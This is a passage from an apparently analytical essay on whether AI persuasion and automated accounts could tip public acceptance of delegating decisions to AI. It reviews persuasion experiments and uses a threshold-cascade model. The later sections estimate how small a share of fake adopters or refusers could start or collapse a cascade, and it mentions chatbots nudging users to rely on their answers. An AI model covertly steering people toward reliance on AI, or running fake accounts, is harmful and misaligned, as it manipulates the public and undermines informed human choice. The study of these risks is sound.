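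Reliance on AI may be easier for a chatbot to bring up than basic income, though. Whenever someone asks for advice about a rash or a contract, the chatbot can encourage them to rely on its answer or to consult a professional. It can therefore affect how much people delegate without starting a debate about AI. Openings for this kind of influence may not be as rare as political openings were in the experiment.

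### When AI argues about AI

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to talk with an AI arguing that AI should make decisions, so the claim that AI can persuade the public to delegate to it is untested. Some of the hundreds of issues in the larger studies may have concerned AI, but an average over many issues doesn't show the effect on any one of them.

The closest study is by Rodriguez-Vega, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Opinion*. They had several AI characters debate technology regulation in front of 120 adolescents and 25 adults. Afterwards, participants wanted more regulation but agreed less about how to govern the technology. The researchers attribute the increase partly to how natural the debate seemed, which may have alarmed people. They did not randomly assign people to watch the debate, and a debate between humans might have had the same effect.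 Still, the result suggests that a fluent AI can make people more cautious about AI.

*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), a smaller study, included the statement that AI must be transparent and explainable to be widely accepted as one of its 29 topics. But its 33 participants took part in only 198 trials, or about seven per topic, which is far too few to measure an effect on any one topic.

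The evidence is stronger for social media. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which presented it favourably to some of them. Attitudes to social media improved by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A chatbot can thus improve attitudes to a technology, at least when people have been asked to discuss it.

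Arguments from people can change opinions of AI in either direction. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered Americans' support for regulation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about a book that warns of human extinction. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Soares co-wrote the book. The audience also chose to attend, so other people might have reacted differently.

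Language models may also favour AI without being told to. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked models for open-ended advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in most of the models' lists, usually in first place. However, recommending AI as something to study or invest in is different from recommending that people defer to its decisions. The title of *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) suggests that models do not reliably prefer algorithms to people.

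In principle, persuasion by AI could reinforce itself by increasing trust in AI, since people who trust AI more are easier for it to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which combined three experiments on conspiracy beliefs, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with a further reduction in belief of about two points. Conversations with AI can also affect trust in it even when AI is not the subject. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), people reported more trust in AI after it had argued for a conspiracy theory than after it had argued against one.

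If trust made people equally receptive to arguments about AI, ten extra points of trust on a 100-point scale would add only about 1.2 points to the effect of the next conversation. Most of each effect fades within a month, so someone who had one such conversation a month would lose more than those 1.2 points between conversations, and the feedback loop between trust and persuasion would die out. Daily conversations would leave less time for fading, but nobody has measured whether their effects would accumulate.

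### Changing private opinions

AI could speed up a shift towards acceptance or rejection in three ways. It could change people's private opinions, reduce how many others they wait for before acting, or supply automated accounts that act as a committed minority or make either side look larger than it is.

The persuasion experiments mainly concern private opinions. If an open conversation about AI were as effective as the one about basic income, and a tenth of the public had one, support would rise by about two percentage points. That is less than an ordinary poll's margin of error, and most of the gain would probably fade within months. A larger effect would require many more people to seek out such conversations, or to have them repeatedly.

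The same methods can weaken an existing view as well as build support for a new one. In the basic-income experiment, the open conversation moved the policy's initial supporters by 0.42 standard deviations and its initial opponents by 0.22. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that AI could lower people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but reports no evidence that AI could raise it. If opinions of AI change in the same way, chatbots may be better at weakening the prevailing view than at strengthening it, whether that view favours or opposes delegation.

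### Reducing the number of others people wait for

People may approve of something without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people in the UK whether they would sign a real petition. A persuasive conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. AI changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the cause, but increased signing mostly among people who did.

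Supporters who haven't acted resemble people in the threshold model who are waiting for others to act. The conversation got some of them to act without anyone else having joined, as a lower threshold would. But the researchers did not measure thresholds, and some supporters may not have known about the petition. One of the petitions opposed facial recognition, so AI can presumably mobilise people against automated decisions too.

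Conversations full of facts about the issue changed attitudes most but were the least effective at getting people to sign. Helping people plan when and how they would act worked better. A chatbot may therefore persuade a doctor that a diagnostic system is accurate without getting her to rely on it. She may still need a plan for using it, or an assurance that she will not be blamed alone for its mistakes. An opponent of the system could likewise help doctors who already distrust it plan a joint objection.

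### One point in the average threshold

Even a small change in thresholds can be decisive if a population is close to its tipping point. In the earlier example with an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of 12 points, a fall of a third of a point was enough to start a cascade. With a standard deviation of 10, it takes about 3.6 points. A one-point change can therefore transform adoption or hardly affect it:

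| Average threshold | Standard deviation | Adoption before | Adoption after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 25% to 24% | 12 | 4.0% | nearly 100% |
| Falls from 25% to 24% | 10 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Falls from 25% to 24% | narrows from 12 to 11.5 | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Rises from 75% to 76% | 12 | 96% | almost zero |
| Rises from 75% to 76% | 10 | 99.2% | 98.9% |

The last two rows show the same effect for rejection. If most people delegate but need to see about three quarters of others doing so, a one-point rise in the average threshold can make delegation collapse or barely change, depending on how much thresholds vary.

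Persuasion could also change the spread of thresholds. In the petition experiments, AI shifted attitudes mostly among people who didn't already support the cause. If it similarly lowered high thresholds more than low ones, people's thresholds would become more alike. In the third row, narrowing the standard deviation by half a point is enough to prevent the cascade, because fewer people are willing to go first. A campaign that mobilised existing supporters would be more likely to start a cascade, even if it changed the average by the same amount.

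The fall in the average threshold also has to last. In the first row, adoption takes seven periods to pass the original tipping point of 8.6%, rising from 4% to 10%. If the average threshold returned to 25% before then, adoption would fall back to 4%. If a period lasts a month and 40% of the effect survives each month, as in the *Levers* study, the one-point fall would shrink to 0.4 points in the second month and 0.16 in the third, and the cascade would never start. An organiser would have to keep repeating the campaign until enough people had adopted.

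Persuasion effects and thresholds measure different things, so it does not follow that the one-point effect of covert persuasion could tip a country. That effect is a change in the share of people who support a policy. The 13 points in the debate experiments are a change in how strongly people agree with a proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. A threshold point is a change in the share of other people who must act before someone will. A radiologist's approval of diagnostic software could rise by 13 points, and she might still not use it until a quarter of her colleagues did. Her threshold could also fall with no change in her opinion, for example if her hospital promised to share the blame for mistakes.

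No fixed formula converts one of these quantities into the other, but researchers could measure the relationship directly. They could randomly assign doctors to talk with an AI that argues either for or against relying on diagnostic software, then ask what percentage of their colleagues would have to use it before they did. If the standard deviation of the answers were 12 percentage points, about 1,100 doctors in each group would be enough to estimate the difference in average threshold to within one point. Asking again a few months later would show whether the difference lasted.

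### Automated accounts

Automated accounts can join a public debate without persuading anyone in conversation. They can hold one position indefinitely, as a committed minority does, and change how many adopters people think they see.

Such accounts already exist. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to exchange messages with the public, and that AI writes a growing share of social-media posts. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes American campaigns experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. Timm and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on propagandists who used its models to write comments on one another's posts, which gave the impression of public engagement. These reports don't establish that the accounts changed anyone's behaviour or their acceptance of AI.

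The threshold model gives a rough estimate of how many fake adopters would be needed to start a cascade. If they make up 1% of the people whose behaviour each person sees, and no one can tell them apart from real adopters, the effect at low levels of adoption is almost the same as lowering everyone's threshold by one point. The share needed is therefore the same as for a committed minority of real people, 0.4% if thresholds have a standard deviation of 12 and 3.7% if they have a standard deviation of 10. Because of hysteresis, removing the fake accounts afterwards would not reverse the cascade.

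Fake refusers could cause a collapse in the same way. If the average threshold were 75% and the standard deviation 12, they would need to make up only 0.4% of what people see. Fake accounts could also delay a shift in either direction. Invented praise for a system could make people who privately distrust it think they are alone, while invented complaints could discourage its supporters from speaking up.

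These percentages probably understate how many accounts would be needed in practice. In the naming experiment, players could not avoid the confederates and lost money whenever they failed to match them. Online, people can ignore an account that praises AI, and they lose no money by disagreeing with it. The experiment with mixed groups of people and language models suggests that automated accounts may also influence people differently than humans do. If people discovered that much of the apparent support was fake, they might discount genuine support as well.

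Fake accounts would matter most where people know little about what others do. Someone deciding whether to let a chatbot manage their savings may have only strangers' posts to go by. A nurse deciding whether to follow triage software can see whether her colleagues follow it, so fake accounts would influence her less.
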